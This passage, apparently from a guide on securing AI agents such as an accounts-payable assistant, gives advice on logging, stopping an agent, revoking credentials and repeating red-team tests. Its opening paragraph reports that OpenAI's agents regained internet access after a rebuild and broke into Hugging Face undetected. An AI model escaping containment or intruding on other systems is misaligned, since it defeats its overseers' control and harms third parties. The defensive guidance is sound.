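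OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, after the agents caused an outage. Staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, but the people leading the response did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. On July 8, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild, the agents regained internet access by another route. They broke into Hugging Face over the following days, and OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The organisations in Anthropic's incidents may have had less chance to respond, since the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusion.

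#### What to log

For each action, the accounts team should be able to find out who started the task, which agent carried it out, what the agent had read, what it requested, which limit allowed or blocked the request, who approved it, and what happened next. This is close to the minimum that OpenAI recommends. OpenAI also advises against copying more private content into the logs than necessary. For example, the log could record an email's ID instead of its full text.

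The log should also include blocked requests. Ten refused payments to unknown accounts in one morning would strongly suggest that somebody was attacking the assistant, even though the company had lost nothing. The agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to their own logs, having a person review any request to delete log entries before it is carried out, and comparing what an agent reports with what other systems recorded.

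#### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

Suppose a clerk discovers at 10 a.m. that the assistant has paid one supplier three times. If the clerk only stops the assistant, anyone who has copied its payment credential can still use it. If the clerk only revokes that credential, the assistant can still read the mailbox with its other credential. Neither step cancels payments that the system has already accepted and scheduled for the afternoon.

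The clerk therefore has to stop the assistant, revoke all its credentials, cancel the scheduled payments, and ask the bank to recall the ones already sent. Before restarting the assistant, the team must also remove the attacker's text from the mailbox and from any notes the assistant saved, or the assistant may read it and be compromised again. If customer records have left the company, the team will need the log to work out which customers to notify.

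OpenAI recommends writing down who responds, how they stop the agent, and what has to happen before it can resume. It also recommends running drills before giving an agent much freedom, including drills for a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data. Software can take narrow steps that the company has approved in advance, such as freezing the payment credential after three refused payments, but people should handle anything serious or unclear.

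#### When to review the limits again

The accounts team should repeat the assumed-compromise test whenever:

- the assistant gains a tool, a credential or access to new data
- a connector's tools, inputs or description change
- somebody raises a limit or removes an approval
- the assistant moves to a different computer or cloud service, or begins working with another agent
- an incident or drill reveals a way around a limit.

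A new model is a reason to repeat the red-team tests. It doesn't change what the credentials permit, but the company may want to check the credentials at the same time.

Some changes happen without notice, as when a connector keeps its description but behaves differently. The team can therefore turn the tester's nine requests into a script and run it every night on an up-to-date copy of the system. If the script ever pays an unknown account, the company should suspend the assistant's payments until somebody finds out why.
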